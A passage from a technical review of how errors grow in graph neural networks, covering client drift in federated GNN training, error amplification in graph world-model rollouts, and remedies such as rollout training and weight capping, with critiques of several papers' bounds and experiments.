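Shared features can reveal private data, so Guo and colleagues add random noise to them before release, which creates a new node error. As with other errors under the mean rule, a hub averages out much of the noise from its leaves, but its own noise reaches them in full.

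### The gap that drifting weights open

To isolate the effect of weights, give clients $a$ and $b$ the same graph and the same input features. Their features for the same nodes after one layer differ by

$$H_a' - H_b' = P(H_a - H_b)W_a + PH_b(W_a - W_b)$$

The first term passes on the gap from earlier layers, and the second is a new gap that comes from the difference in weights. ReLU cannot widen either one. Taking norms gives

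$$\mathrm{gap}' \le \|P\|\,\|W_a\|\;\mathrm{gap} + \|P\|\,\|H_b\|\,\|W_a - W_b\|$$

This is the recurrence for errors that enter at every layer, with $c = \|P\|\|W_a\|$ and $\varepsilon = \|P\|\|H_b\|\|W_a - W_b\|$. Suppose $\|W_a\|$ is 1.1, the weights differ by 0.05, and rescaling keeps each client's features at size 1. The table compares this gap with one that comes only from the input features, as when two clients use slightly different encoders.

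| Layers | Weights differ by 0.05, $\|P\| = 1$ | Inputs differ by 0.05, $\|P\| = 1$ | Weights differ by 0.05, $\|P\| = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.87 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.11 | above 2 |
| 16 | 1.80 | 0.23 | above 2 |

Like a missing edge, a difference in weights acts in every layer, so in a deep network it has a larger effect than an equally large difference in inputs. Two sets of features of size 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the bound of 1.80 after 16 layers is barely informative, and from 17 layers on the bound exceeds 2. If the features are not kept at size 1, they can grow to 4.6 in 16 layers, and the gap between the two sets is then at most 3.3.

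Message passing affects this bound only through $\|P\|$, which is 1 under the GCN's normalisation. Replacing $P$ with the identity matrix, so that the network processes each node alone, also gives a norm of 1 and the same 1.80. The growth in the first column therefore comes from the weights and the depth. Sum aggregation would also contribute to the growth, because its norm exceeds 1 on any graph in which two edges share a node.

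Relative to the class signal, message passing can still make drift worse. Take the whole star with the mean rule and self-loops, and let client A have a weight of 1 in every layer and client B a weight of 1.05. After four layers, the leaves have these values:

| | A's network | B's network |
|---|---|---|
| With message passing | 10.13 and 9.88 | 12.31 and 12.00 |
| Without message passing | 12 and 8 | 14.59 and 9.72 |

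B's values are 21.6% higher than A's in both rows. With a cut-off of 10, B's network classifies all four leaves correctly without message passing but misclassifies two of them with it. Like the hub error under over-smoothing, this shift matters because averaging has brought the classes closer together.

### Through a round of averaging and back

At the end of a round, the server replaces both weights with their average, 1.025, which closes the gap between the clients. The averaged network may still misclassify leaves, depending on its depth. Suppose each client had fitted a cut-off to its own network, 10 for A and 12.16 for B. The averaged cut-off is 11.08, and the averaged network gives the leaves 11.18 and 10.90, so it classifies them all correctly. With six layers or more, the averaged cut-off lies above all four leaves, and the first two are misclassified. The network's output depends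 on the weight's $L$-th power, so averaging the weights does not average the outputs, and as layers are added the leaves' values soon become so close together that this mismatch causes errors.

Local training then reopens the gap. Suppose a weight's best value is 1.2 for A's data and 0.8 for B's, and each client moves 60% of the way to its own best value in every round. Starting from 0, the clients reach 0.72 and 0.48, and the server averages these to 0.60. In the next round they reach 0.96 and 0.72, then 1.06 and 0.82, and the average approaches 1. After local training, the clients differ by 0.24 in every round, which is 60% of the distance between the two best values, so the drift does not accumulate.

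The clients can move at different speeds. If B covered only 20% of its distance per round, the average would settle at 1.1, nearer to A's best value, because the faster client pulls the shared weight further. Drift would grow from round to round only if something else happened, such as steps overshooting or the best values moving apart as the shared weights change.

Kabgere and Shylaja (2026), in *On the Geometric Coherence of Global Aggregation in Federated Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the drift does grow from round to round. They say averaging distorts how the shared network passes messages, each client corrects the distortion for its own graph, and these corrections conflict more strongly at the next averaging. They trained a two-layer GCN for 200 rounds with 12 clients, two from each of six datasets. Over the last 20 rounds, the average cosine between two clients' updates was −0.013,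 which means the updates were nearly at right angles. They describe this slight interference as persisting throughout training, which fits a drift that recurs each round better than one that grows.

### Does the graph make averaging worse?

Kabgere and Shylaja's account rests on the fact that the same weights have different effects on different graphs, as the eigenvalues of $P$ show. To keep a class signal at constant strength, a client whose signal lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5 needs a weight of 2, and one with eigenvalue 0.8 needs 1.25. The average of the two weights, 1.625, multiplies the first client's signal by 0.81 per layer and the second's by 1.3. After four layers, the signals are at 0.44 and 2.86 times their original strength.

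Their numerical example of the danger is less specific to graphs. One client holds a chain of three nodes and learns a weight of +1, another holds a triangle and learns −1, and the average is 0, so the shared network passes no messages. The same cancellation would happen if two clients fit straight lines with slopes of +1 and −1. The proposed correction is for the server to give less weight to clients whose updates point away from the consensus. To derive this rule without access to the clients' graphs, they assume that the graphs hardly affect how weights translate into outputs, which removes the effect the rule is meant to address.

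Most of their results for the method are simulation-based estimates, not training runs. The estimated gain is 3.7 percentage points for GraphSAGE combined with SCAFFOLD, a federated method that corrects the usual bias in each client's steps. In a later study, they ran a correction built from the same three steps on another set of clients, and GraphSAGE with SCAFFOLD lost 4.2 points. The correction produced a significant gain in one of eight combinations of network and training method.

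Tan and colleagues call the spectral version of the problem spectral client drift. They showed that the distribution of eigenvalues differs between clients' subgraphs. To reduce the drift, they added a training penalty that keeps each client's treatment of smooth and sharp patterns close to the shared model's. The table gives percentage accuracy with ten clients.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
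| FedAvg | 81.9 | 74.3 |
| With the spectral penalty | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| With shared class information | 83.2 | 75.6 |
| With both | 83.4 | 76.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy by 0.7 points on its own and by 0.2 to 0.4 points when added to the shared class information, and it helped more where the clients' eigenvalues differed more. Spectral drift may therefore be real, but correcting it added less than a percentage point of accuracy on these datasets. The differences in eigenvalues were measured from the graphs, but the claim that they cause the weights to drift is inferred from the accuracy gains.

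A cleaner test would compare networks that pass messages during training with networks that do not. *Dissecting Federated-Graph Aggregation under Domain Shift* (Zhou, Tam and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its main network, PMLP-GCN, trains as an ordinary network on each node alone and adds message passing only when it makes predictions. As training went on, the clients' largest weight changes overlapped on fewer and fewer weights. After 200 rounds of FedAvg, only 5% of pairs of clients from different domains had updates pointing in opposing directions.

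Averaging the clients' weights weakens what only a few clients have learned. If two of six equal clients change a weight by 0.3 and the other four leave it alone, the average change is 0.1. Zhou and colleagues call this signal dilution. It can also occur in a network that passes no messages during training, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on a graph.

They also compared PMLP-GCN's updates with those of a plain network and found that PMLP-GCN's were closer to being at right angles to one another. Message passing during training cannot explain that difference, because neither network uses it. Their accuracy figures are not much help either. On a two-class task with Twitch users, PMLP-GCN reached 56.5% under FedAvg, while GraphSAGE, which does pass messages in training, reached 41.2%, which is worse than guessing. After Zhou and colleagues applied their remedy, FedIA, three pairings of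 training method and network all averaged 59.82% with almost no variation between runs, as would happen if the networks gave every node the same label.

### Structural negative transfer

*Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Kabgere and Shylaja, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace harm to graph structure. It measures harm as a client's accuracy when it trains alone minus its accuracy in the federation. Three of the six clients each held a citation network, and the other three each held a synthetic graph with more links per node. Each client kept its own input and output layers, so the server averaged only a shared two-layer network in the middle. One client with a synthetic graph reached 50% accuracy alone and 22% to 30% in the federation.

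To predict which clients will be harmed, they compute a degree divergence for each client before training. They divide every node's degree by the number of nodes in its graph, then measure how far the client's distribution of these values is from that of all other clients combined. The table shows how strongly this divergence correlated with harm.

| Test | Data points | Correlation with harm |
|---|---|---|
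| Six clients, FedProx | 6 | 0.90 |
| Six clients, FedAvg | 6 | 0.63 |
| Twenty clients, FedProx | 20 | 0.49 |
| Twenty clients, FedAvg | 20 | 0.53 |
| One synthetic client, varying link density | 18 | 0.50 |
| Graph surgery, 800 nodes | 120 | 0.07 |
| Graph surgery, 3,000 nodes | 36 | 0.08 |

The correlation fell by almost half when the federation grew, and a rank-based version was no longer significant. A second statistic, based on eigenvalues, dropped from 0.97 to 0.15 under FedProx, a version of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the server's weights. With six clients, this statistic had mostly separated the real graphs from the synthetic ones, and the same split happened to separate the clients that suffered from those that did not.

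Kabgere and Shylaja used graph surgery to test whether structure alone causes the harm. They kept the nodes, classes and features fixed and changed only the link probabilities, in six steps from a very unusual graph to one like the other clients'. Harm hardly changed with degree divergence. The correlation over 120 runs was 0.07, compatible with true values between about −0.11 and 0.25, and well below the 0.5 in the earlier density test. That test drew new features and labels for each density, so its correlation may have come from differences in how easy the classes were to tell apart. The surgery covers only one way of altering a graph, and a combination of structure and features could still be responsible.

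They then examined how strongly each client influences the average. In all 24 repetitions, the densely linked client's weight changes were only 62% to 98% of the average size of the other clients' changes. This client is like the slower client B, whose best value counts for less. Rescaling its updates raised accuracy by 8 points on average, but the effect varied so much that it was not statistically significant ($p = 0.17$).

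To remedy the harm, they strengthened FedProx's penalty on drift for clients with unusual graphs, which raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 76.2% over ten repetitions ($p = 0.001$). The gain came from the stronger penalty, not from information about graph structure. The new penalties averaged 0.68, compared with 0.02 in the baseline, and accuracy reached 76.9% when every client received the same penalty of 0.68. This suggests that drift considerably reduced accuracy in this federation, whatever caused it.

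These experiments measure final accuracy in networks with two shared layers. They do not measure the gap between clients' features for the same nodes at each layer, so they cannot show whether that gap grows with depth. With $\|P\| = 1$, the bound on the gap rises only from 0.05 to 0.11 over two layers.

### Different encoders and missing data types

When clients use different encoders, the same feature column may hold different information for each client. Suppose client A's encoder puts the useful number in the first column and random noise in the second, and client B's encoder does the reverse. A learns the weights $(1, 0)$ and B learns $(0, 1)$. The server's average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, halves the signal for both and adds half the noise. Giving each client its own input layer, as Kabgere and Shylaja do, lets each client convert its columns to a common layout before the shared layers.

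Some mismatch remains even when clients have private input layers. Kabgere and Shylaja gave one client up to four times as many features as the others, on the same kind of graph, and that client lost up to 27 percentage points by joining the federation. Clients with fewer features than the others lost about 6 points. Over 21 runs, the size of the mismatch had a correlation of 0.54 with the harm, which is stronger evidence than the surgery provided for topology.

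A client may also lack a data type altogether, such as the images of some products. It can generate the missing features, but their errors then enter message passing like any other input error. *Towards Robust Federated Multimodal Graph Learning under Modality Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FedMPO for this case. FedMPO generates the missing features from the node's other data and its neighbours, estimates how uncertain each generated feature is, and gives uncertain ones less weight when it combines a node's data types. The server also gives less weight to clients with high uncertainty, large reconstruction errors or much missing data. For example, if one client lacks 10% of its data and another lacks 70%, but they are otherwise identical, the first gets 65% of the weight in the average and the second gets 35%.

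Zhang, Wang and colleagues motivate this design by claiming that message passing amplifies errors in generated features within a client and that averaging reinforces them across clients, but they derive neither step. Their first theorem, on convergence, does not involve message passing. It assumes that clients with less reliable data send noisier weight updates, and shows that giving those clients less weight in the average reduces the noise they contribute. Its extension from one round to many is also incomplete, because the clients' weights in the average, which change from round to round, define the quantity being minimised.

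The second theorem treats each data type's features at a single node as the true value plus independent noise, and bounds the error after FedMPO combines them. The analysis stops before the next round of message passing, so it doesn't show how the error affects neighbours. Independence is also a strong assumption when one generator produces the features.

The theorem also implies that a generated feature's influence vanishes as its estimated uncertainty goes to infinity, but in FedMPO that uncertainty always lies between 0 and 1. For a node with one observed and one generated data type, the generated one therefore keeps at least 27% of the weight in the combination, however poor it is. A separate fallback can reduce its influence by shifting weight towards graph-based features, but these come from the neighbours and can contain errors too.

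Averaging the clients' weights does not by itself amplify an error. If one of ten equal clients has a weight that is 0.05 too high, all ten start the next round with that weight 0.005 too high. The error spreads and shrinks, much as one node's error does under mean aggregation. It keeps its full size only if all clients make the same mistake, which could happen if they share a flawed generator. The error would grow over many rounds only if local training enlarged it by more than averaging shrinks it, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

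Their ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the components are useful. Replacing the reliability-based average with FedAvg lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points on six datasets, and removing the generator usually lowered it more. Any benefit of the components could explain these differences in final accuracy. The ablations also lack a control like Kabgere and Shylaja's uniform penalty, such as random client weights that are as uneven as the reliability-based ones.

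On one product dataset, methods that use the graph do not lose more accuracy than other methods as data disappear. We would expect them to lose more if message passing strongly amplified the errors from missing data. FedMVP and FedMAC are federated methods for data without a graph.

| Method | 30% missing | 70% missing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGCN | 82.0 | 74.2 | 7.8 |
| FedGraphSAGE | 73.2 | 67.8 | 5.3 |
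| FedMVP | 77.4 | 65.2 | 12.2 |
| FedMAC | 81.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| FedMPO | 85.7 | 81.4 | 4.3 |

The two methods designed without a graph had the largest and the smallest loss. The table therefore provides no evidence that message passing amplifies errors, though it cannot rule this out because the methods differ in many other ways.

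## How do errors grow when a network runs on its own predictions?

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so any errors in it carry into the next step. A rollout has no correction like the server's averaging in federated training, which pulls the clients back together after every round.

Learned simulators use rollouts to approximate the solutions of partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as temperature or fluid velocity change over space and time. Graph world models use rollouts for planning, predicting how a graph of agents, tools and tasks will change when someone acts on it. *Graph World Model* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents the action as a node linked to the nodes it affects, so message passing spreads its effects. A planner can run several candidate action sequences through the model and choose the one with the best predicted outcome.

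Let $F$ be the network, $u$ the true state, $\hat u$ the predicted state and $u'$ the true next state. The error after one more step is

$$F(\hat u) - u' = [F(\hat u) - F(u)] + [F(u) - u']$$

The first bracket is the effect of a wrong input, and the second is the error the network would make on a correct one. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the second bracket never exceeds $\varepsilon$, each step multiplies the error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$. This is the same recurrence as for errors that enter at every layer, with rollout steps in place of layers. *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) derives it for PDE simulators in general, so it doesn't depend on a graph. Song and Cai ask how the graph changes $L$.

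### The graph error amplification factor

When the edges stay fixed during the rollout, Song and Cai bound $L$ by the graph error amplification factor,

$$\mathrm{GEAF} = \rho(A)\,\prod_\ell \|W_\ell\|$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix and the product runs over the network's weight matrices. With an activation function of Lipschitz constant 1, GEAF takes the place of $c$ in the formula for accumulating fresh errors, and $k$ steps can also enlarge the initial error by up to $\mathrm{GEAF}^k$. The same weights should therefore allow faster growth on a densely linked graph than on a chain.

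GEAF contains $\rho(A)$ once, which is correct for a network that aggregates once per rollout step. For a network with two layers of sum aggregation, it should contain $\rho(A)^2$. On the four-leaf star, where $\rho(A) = 2$, two such layers with weights of 1 turn a hub error of 1 into a hub error of 4, but GEAF is only 2. Song and Cai do use $\rho(A)^\ell$ when they plot the factor against depth.

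A bigger problem is that the bound uses the wrong matrix. The paper's example network aggregates with symmetric normalisation, whose norm is 1 on any graph with at least one edge. The proof in the appendix starts from a normalised update but, a line later, bounds it with the norm of the raw matrix $A$, without giving a reason. The bound is still valid for a single aggregation because the raw norm is never smaller than the normalised one, but the topology term no longer describes the network. With the correct norm, that term equals 1 for a chain, a star and a complete graph.

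On the four-leaf star with a weight of 0.9, an error can grow by a factor of 1.8 per step with the raw adjacency matrix, or 357-fold over ten steps. Under symmetric normalisation, a hub error moves back and forth between the hub and the leaves and shrinks by a tenth at each step, leaving 35% after ten steps. The raw spectral radius would be the right term for a network whose nodes sum their neighbours' features.

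The same substitution weakens Song and Cai's argument that different operators govern rollout amplification and over-smoothing. They compare normalised propagation, which stays near 1, with powers of the raw spectral radius, which grow quickly. Much of that contrast comes from using different matrices for what could be the same network.

### What the rollouts measured

Song and Cai tested the theory on seven kinds of graph with 50 nodes. In the small-world graphs, most links are local and a few are random. In the scale-free graphs, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, which creates hubs. The growth slope is how much the logarithm of the mean squared error changes per step between steps 4 and 32. The table also gives the factor divided by $\rho(A)$, which leaves the contribution of the weights.

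| Graph | $\rho(A)$ | Factor | Factor ÷ $\rho(A)$ | Growth slope | Squared error at step 32 | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 | −0.0075 | 0.00050 | 0 of 3 |
| Tree | 2.5 | 11.8 | 4.7 | −0.0042 | 0.00040 | 0 of 3 |
| Grid | 3.7 | 16.0 | 4.4 | −0.0071 | 0.00027 | 1 of 3 |
| Small-world | 4.2 | 19.2 | 4.6 | +0.0008 | 0.00045 | 1 of 3 |
| Scale-free | 5.9 | 24.3 | 4.1 | +0.0005 | 0.00029 | 3 of 3 |
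| Star | 7.0 | 29.4 | 4.2 | −0.0039 | 0.00019 | 0 of 3 |
| Complete | 49.0 | 224.9 | 4.6 | 0.0000 | 0.00017 | 0 of 3 |

If the error grew as fast as the factor allows, the slope for the squared error would be about 4.3 on the chain and 10.8 on the complete graph, using natural logarithms. The largest measured slope is 0.0008, or at most 5% growth over 28 steps, whichever base the logarithm has. The error shrank on four of the seven graphs.

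The order of the graphs fits the theory somewhat better. The rank correlation between factor and slope over the seven rows is 0.64, but with so few graphs, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. When the factor is divided by $\rho(A)$, which brings it closer to the right factor for a normalised network, the correlation drops to 0.04. Song and Cai also plot the individual runs and describe a positive trend, but they give no coefficient.

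They expected the factor to predict the slope better than it predicts the final error, because the final error may level off at a floor. But their derivation treats an upper bound on the error as an approximate equality, and an upper bound doesn't determine how fast the error grows. The floor they give, $\varepsilon/(1-L)$, exists only if $L$ is below 1. Substituting the chain's factor of 8.7 for $L$ gives a negative error.

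A true growth factor below 1 would explain the flat curves. With a factor of 0.5, for example, the error reaches 94% of its limit by step 4 and hardly changes afterwards. An injection experiment by Song and Cai supports this explanation. They disturbed nodes at several distances on chain and scale-free graphs, and after 20 steps the squared error was below $10^{-12}$ in every model that had not already diverged. They conclude that fixed-edge rollouts often contract.

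The final errors may be a poor measure of the models, because the simulator adds unpredictable random noise with a variance of 0.0001 to every feature at each step. The squared errors at step 32 are only 1.7 to 5 times that variance, so a perfect model might do about as well. The error also tends to fall as the factor rises (rank correlation −0.82), which is the opposite of amplification. This could be because nodes with more neighbours average out more of the noise.

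### Why did the plain GCN diverge?

The large errors come mainly from the plain GCN. On scale-free graphs, its median squared error reached 6.5 billion after 32 steps. A message-passing network with learned messages had an error of 0.00022 on the same graphs, and a graph transformer had 0.0004, so the graph alone cannot explain the divergence. When Song and Cai raised the density of random graphs, the GCN's error rose quickly, while the errors of two other world models stayed low.

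The GCN already has a large error at the first step, before errors can accumulate, so part of its failure is that it did not learn the dynamics. If its squared error on scale-free graphs started near 1, the unsquared error would have to grow by a factor of about 1.4 per step, far below the factor of 24, for the squared error to reach 6.5 billion.

The network in the printed equation passes its features through tanh, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, and then multiplies them by a weight matrix. An average error of about 80,000 per feature would need enormous weights, so the GCN in the experiment presumably had a different form.

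The divergence counts are also inconsistent. The counts in the table add up to 5 of 21, but in a separate comparison Song and Cai report that the plain GCN alone diverged in 10 of 21 cases. They describe its error on star graphs as exploding, although the table shows no divergence on star graphs. The counts are therefore poor evidence for or against the factor.

### When the network also predicts the edges

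In many agent systems the edges also change, as when a planner hands a task to a different tool. A dynamic-edge model predicts both the next adjacency matrix and the next features. Song and Cai score each possible edge from the features $h_i$ and $h_j$ at its two ends, using $\mathrm{sigmoid}(h_i^\top Q h_j)$, where $Q$ is a learned matrix and the sigmoid keeps the score between 0 and 1.

This creates a feedback loop between features and edges. Suppose the hub of the star has the value 2, a leaf has the value 1, and $Q = 1$. The edge between them gets a score of 0.88. If an error lowers the hub to 0.5, the score falls to 0.62, and messages along that edge are about 30% weaker in the next step, even if the hub's value has recovered by then.

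Let $e^X$ be the size of the node error and $e^A$ the size of the error in the adjacency matrix. Leaving out the fresh errors, their joint bound is

$$\begin{pmatrix} e^X \\ e^A \end{pmatrix}_{k+1} \le \begin{pmatrix} L_X & L_A \\ M_X & M_A \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e^X \\ e^A \end{pmatrix}_k$$

$L_X$ and $M_A$ describe how each kind of error carries over to itself. $L_A$ describes how edge errors cause node errors, and $M_X$ how node errors cause edge errors. Call the matrix $B$. Its spectral radius is

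$$\rho(B) = \tfrac12\left[L_X + M_A + \sqrt{(L_X - M_A)^2 + 4L_AM_X}\right]$$

which exceeds both $L_X$ and $M_A$ whenever $L_A$ and $M_X$ are positive. Two errors that would each fade alone can therefore grow together. Take $L_X = 0.9$, $M_A = 0.8$, $L_A = 0.5$ and $M_X = 0.2$, and start with a node error of 0.1. If the bound holds with equality, the errors are:

| Step | Node error, fixed edges | Node error, predicted edges | Edge error |
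|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.278 | 0.150 |

The long-run growth factor is 1.17. When $L_X$ and $M_A$ are both below 1, the two errors grow exactly when $L_AM_X > (1-L_X)(1-M_A)$. Here the right-hand side is 0.02, so the errors would fade only if $M_X$ were below 0.04.

Song and Cai found $\rho(B) > \max(L_X, M_A)$ in all 108 dynamic-edge models they trained, and reported a sign test with $p < 10^{-30}$. The test adds no evidence because positive coupling mathematically guarantees the inequality, as they acknowledge. They instead emphasize the size of the excess, which averaged about 155. That number is a difference between bounds, and errors cannot grow that fast for long. With 50 nodes and edge weights between 0 and 1, the adjacency error cannot exceed 50. An error of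 0.01 that grew 155-fold per step would exceed that limit at the second step.

The coefficients of $B$ are hard to estimate, so Song and Cai propose GEAF as a substitute and prove that $\rho(B)$ is at most twice GEAF. The proof requires the size of the whole feature table to be no larger than the norm of $A$. On a chain of 50 nodes with eight features each, this limits the typical feature value to a magnitude of about 0.1. The proof also assumes, without deriving it, that the edge row of $B$ is no larger than the node row.

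Song and Cai's more useful evidence comes from training two of the world models on either fixed or changing edges, then testing both versions on rollouts with changing edges. They compared the versions on six kinds of graph with three random seeds each. Training on changing edges cut the error about elevenfold and gave the better result in all 36 comparisons. This is strong evidence that a model needs training on changing edges if it must predict them, but weaker evidence about feedback between the two kinds of error, because the fixed-edge models had never learned to predict edges.

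The benefit did not appear on Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders. In predicting future links, the fixed-edge model had an average precision of 0.820 and the dynamic-edge model 0.805, with a spread of up to 0.016 between runs.

A similar mismatch arises when the whole graph changes between training and use. Models that Song and Cai trained on one kind of graph and ran on another had a median squared error of 0.196 after 20 steps, about 650 times the usual level.

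### From wrong predictions to worse plans

A planner's regret is the reward it loses by choosing actions with the learned model instead of the true dynamics. Rewards add up over the plan, and so do the errors in predicting them. In the simplest case in Song and Cai's appendix, the model has a growth factor of 1, the initial state is exact, and a state error of a given size changes the reward by at most the same amount. Each step then adds a state error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the total error in the predicted reward is at most

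$$\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

for a plan of $H$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.45 for ten steps and 4.96 for 32, so a plan about three times as long can be eleven times as wrong without any error growing exponentially.

In the experiments, regret was much larger over 32 steps than over one step on every kind of graph. Some of that increase is automatic, since a planner that loses the same amount at every step loses 32 times as much over 32 steps.

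Compounding error does not explain the results on simulated agent tasks well. Success rates were 48% to 49% for one-step plans, fell to 41% to 42% at five steps, and stayed there at ten and twenty. A model that ignored the graph did as well as the others, so message passing did not noticeably worsen the early drop, whatever caused it.

### Error-Aware GWM

Song and Cai's remedy, Error-Aware GWM, adds three penalties to the usual one-step training loss:

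- The spectral penalty is the sum of the squared norms of the weight matrices, which discourages a large growth factor.
- The rollout penalty runs the model for several steps on its own predictions and adds up the squared errors.
- The critical-node penalty gives more weight to errors at central nodes, measured by degree or a similar score.

They compared it with simpler ways of stabilising a plain GCN, over seven kinds of graph with three seeds each.

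| Model | Diverged | Median squared error at step 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 10 of 21 | 0.995 |
| With gradient clipping | 8 of 21 | 0.987 |
| With weight decay | 4 of 21 | 1.091 |
| With a cap on weight norms | 4 of 21 | 0.364 |
| Error-Aware GWM | 0 of 21 | 0.00027 |

Keeping the weights small prevents some explosions but doesn't make the forecasts accurate. For example, the GCN with weight decay came close to predicting a constant. We can't tell from the table which penalty in Error-Aware GWM accounts for its low error, because the penalties weren't removed one at a time. The penalties also aren't necessary for low error on scale-free graphs, where the message-passing network and the graph transformer had errors of the same order without them.

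The evidence for the critical-node penalty is mixed. On star graphs, an error injected at the hub reached a larger share of nodes than on any other kind of graph. But in a simulated tree of agents calling one another, errors injected at hubs travelled fewer steps than errors injected at random nodes, perhaps because hubs are closer to the other nodes. When Song and Cai corrected the predictions at a tenth of the nodes during a rollout, choosing nodes by a local version of GEAF reduced the error by 12.9%, compared with 22.4% for the best possible choice. The local score is a node's degree times a constant, so it ranks nodes in the same order as degree.

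### Training a simulator on its own mistakes

The rollout penalty comes from work on learned physics simulators, most of which run on grids. One-step training gives the network only correct inputs, so it favors a small $\varepsilon$ regardless of the growth factor. Suppose model A has $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a growth factor of 1.2, while model B has $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and a growth factor of 0.8. A's accumulated error bound is half of B's after one step and stays lower through step four. B's bound is lower from step five onward, and by step 32 the bounds are 17 for A and 0.1 for B. Comparing losses at step four would still favor A, so the training horizon has to be long enough for B's advantage to appear.

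*Transolver-σ* (2026) traces the field's methods to two earlier papers. In 2022, Brandstetter and colleagues introduced pushforward training, which gives the network states it generated itself, and temporal bundling, which predicts several time steps in one call. Bundling four time steps, for example, cuts 32 uses of the network's own output to eight. In 2023, Lippe and colleagues proposed PDE-Refiner, which improves each prediction over several passes before the simulator reuses it.

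*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a simulator on its own rollouts. Scheduled sampling replaces some of the true inputs with the network's own predictions during training. CausalBPTT runs a full rollout of several steps and computes a weighted loss on each step. On a two-dimensional flow, all the methods reduced error build-up compared with training on true inputs alone, and their advantage widened over a 56-step test. CausalBPTT made one-step predictions measurably worse, while scheduled sampling gave similar gains on long rollouts and preserved more one-step accuracy.

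Adding noise to the training inputs is cheaper because it needs no rollout. *MeshTok* (2026) uses noise with a relative strength of 0.01. A linear model illustrates the effect. If the noise has variance $s^2$ and the training data vary along some pattern with variance $v$, least-squares training on noisy inputs and clean targets multiplies the model's growth factor for that pattern by

$$\frac{v}{v + s^2}$$

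Suppose the true dynamics on the star leave the features unchanged, the shared part of the features has a standard deviation of 1, and differences between leaves have a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise of 0.01 then lowers the growth factor to 0.9999 for a shared error and to 0.5 for a difference between leaves. After ten steps, a shared error keeps 99.9% of its size and a difference between leaves keeps 0.1%. The noise therefore suppresses errors that push the rollout towards states rare in the training data, but it also erases real small differences between leaves at the same rate.

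Other methods change how the simulator uses its predictions. The model in *DiffusionRollout* (2026) predicts several future frames at once, and it can keep all of them or only the first few before predicting again. Keeping more frames means fewer calls to the network, but the later frames, which become the next input, may be less reliable. The method draws several samples of the same forecast, estimates the uncertainty from their spread, and uses that estimate to choose how many frames to keep.

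In a hybrid simulator, a neural network corrects a conventional numerical solver. *INC* (2025) puts the correction inside the equation instead of adding it to the solver's output. The solver then multiplies the network's mistake by the length of the time step, so with a time step of 0.01, a mistake of 0.1 shifts the state by about 0.001.

*Same Target, Different Origins* (2026) trains a network's internal features to match across rollouts that reach the same moment from different starting points. A forecast of step ten contains ten steps of error if it starts from the true state at step zero, but only five if it starts from the true state at step five.

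Some error growth comes from the system being simulated. In a chaotic system such as the weather, two nearly identical states separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the largest Lyapunov exponent. An accurate simulator has to reproduce this separation, so a training method that forced the simulator's growth factor below 1 would make the simulation wrong. If the true growth factor is 1.2 per step, an initial error of 0.0001 reaches 1 after about 50 steps, and making the starting state ten times more accurate delays this by only about 13 steps.

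## What limits the growth, and at what cost?

If each layer multiplies the existing error by $c$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, a remedy can lower $c$, lower $\varepsilon$, or correct wrong values directly. Refreshing stored features more often lowers $\varepsilon$, and the spectral penalty in Error-Aware GWM lowers $c$. Most general remedies also lower $c$, but they shrink correct features along with wrong ones.

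### Capping the weights

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which sets $\|W\|$ to 1. A Lipschitz penalty instead adds the norms to the training loss, which discourages large weights but still allows them. With ReLU and $\|P\| \le 1$, capping $\|W\|$ at 1 prevents any input error from growing. Under sum aggregation on the star, $\|P\|$ is 2, so the same guarantee requires weight norms of at most 0.5.

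The cap also does not change the graph's own contribution. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) bounds a GCN's response to feature errors using the weight norms and the sum of normalised walks from each node. Each walk contributes the product of the entries of $P$ along it. For long walks on the star with self-loops, the sum approaches 1.36 at the hub and 0.86 at a leaf, whatever the GCN's weights.

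Capping the weights is less effective against wrong edges than against feature errors. *Graph Vector Field* (2026), a framework for estimating health risks from wearable sensors, uses spectral normalisation to bound the effect of a changed graph by the product of the weight norms. That product bounds the growth of feature errors, but a changed edge adds a new error in every layer, so a bound on its effect must also include the depth and the feature size.

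Arghal and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole graph filter instead of limiting the weights alone. This constant is the filter's largest absolute value on the graph's eigenvalues. They train as usual and, after each update, adjust the filter's coefficients so that the constant should stay below a chosen limit. If the graph changes over time, they enforce the limit on a random sample of eigenvalues. For filters with five coefficients, 2,617 samples are enough to guarantee with 99% probability that at most 5% of the eigenvalues, weighted by how often they are sampled, break the limit.

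The correction step can accept filters that exceed the limit, because it rotates the constraint into a simpler form, and a rotation preserves Euclidean length but not the largest entry. On the star with a limit of 1, it accepts $0.58I + 0.35A$, whose value at the eigenvalue 2 is 1.28. Limiting each filter separately is also weaker than limiting the whole layer. A layer with 64 features in and 64 out has 4,096 filters, and if all of them reach a limit of $c$ at the same eigenvalue, the layer can multiply an error by $64c$.

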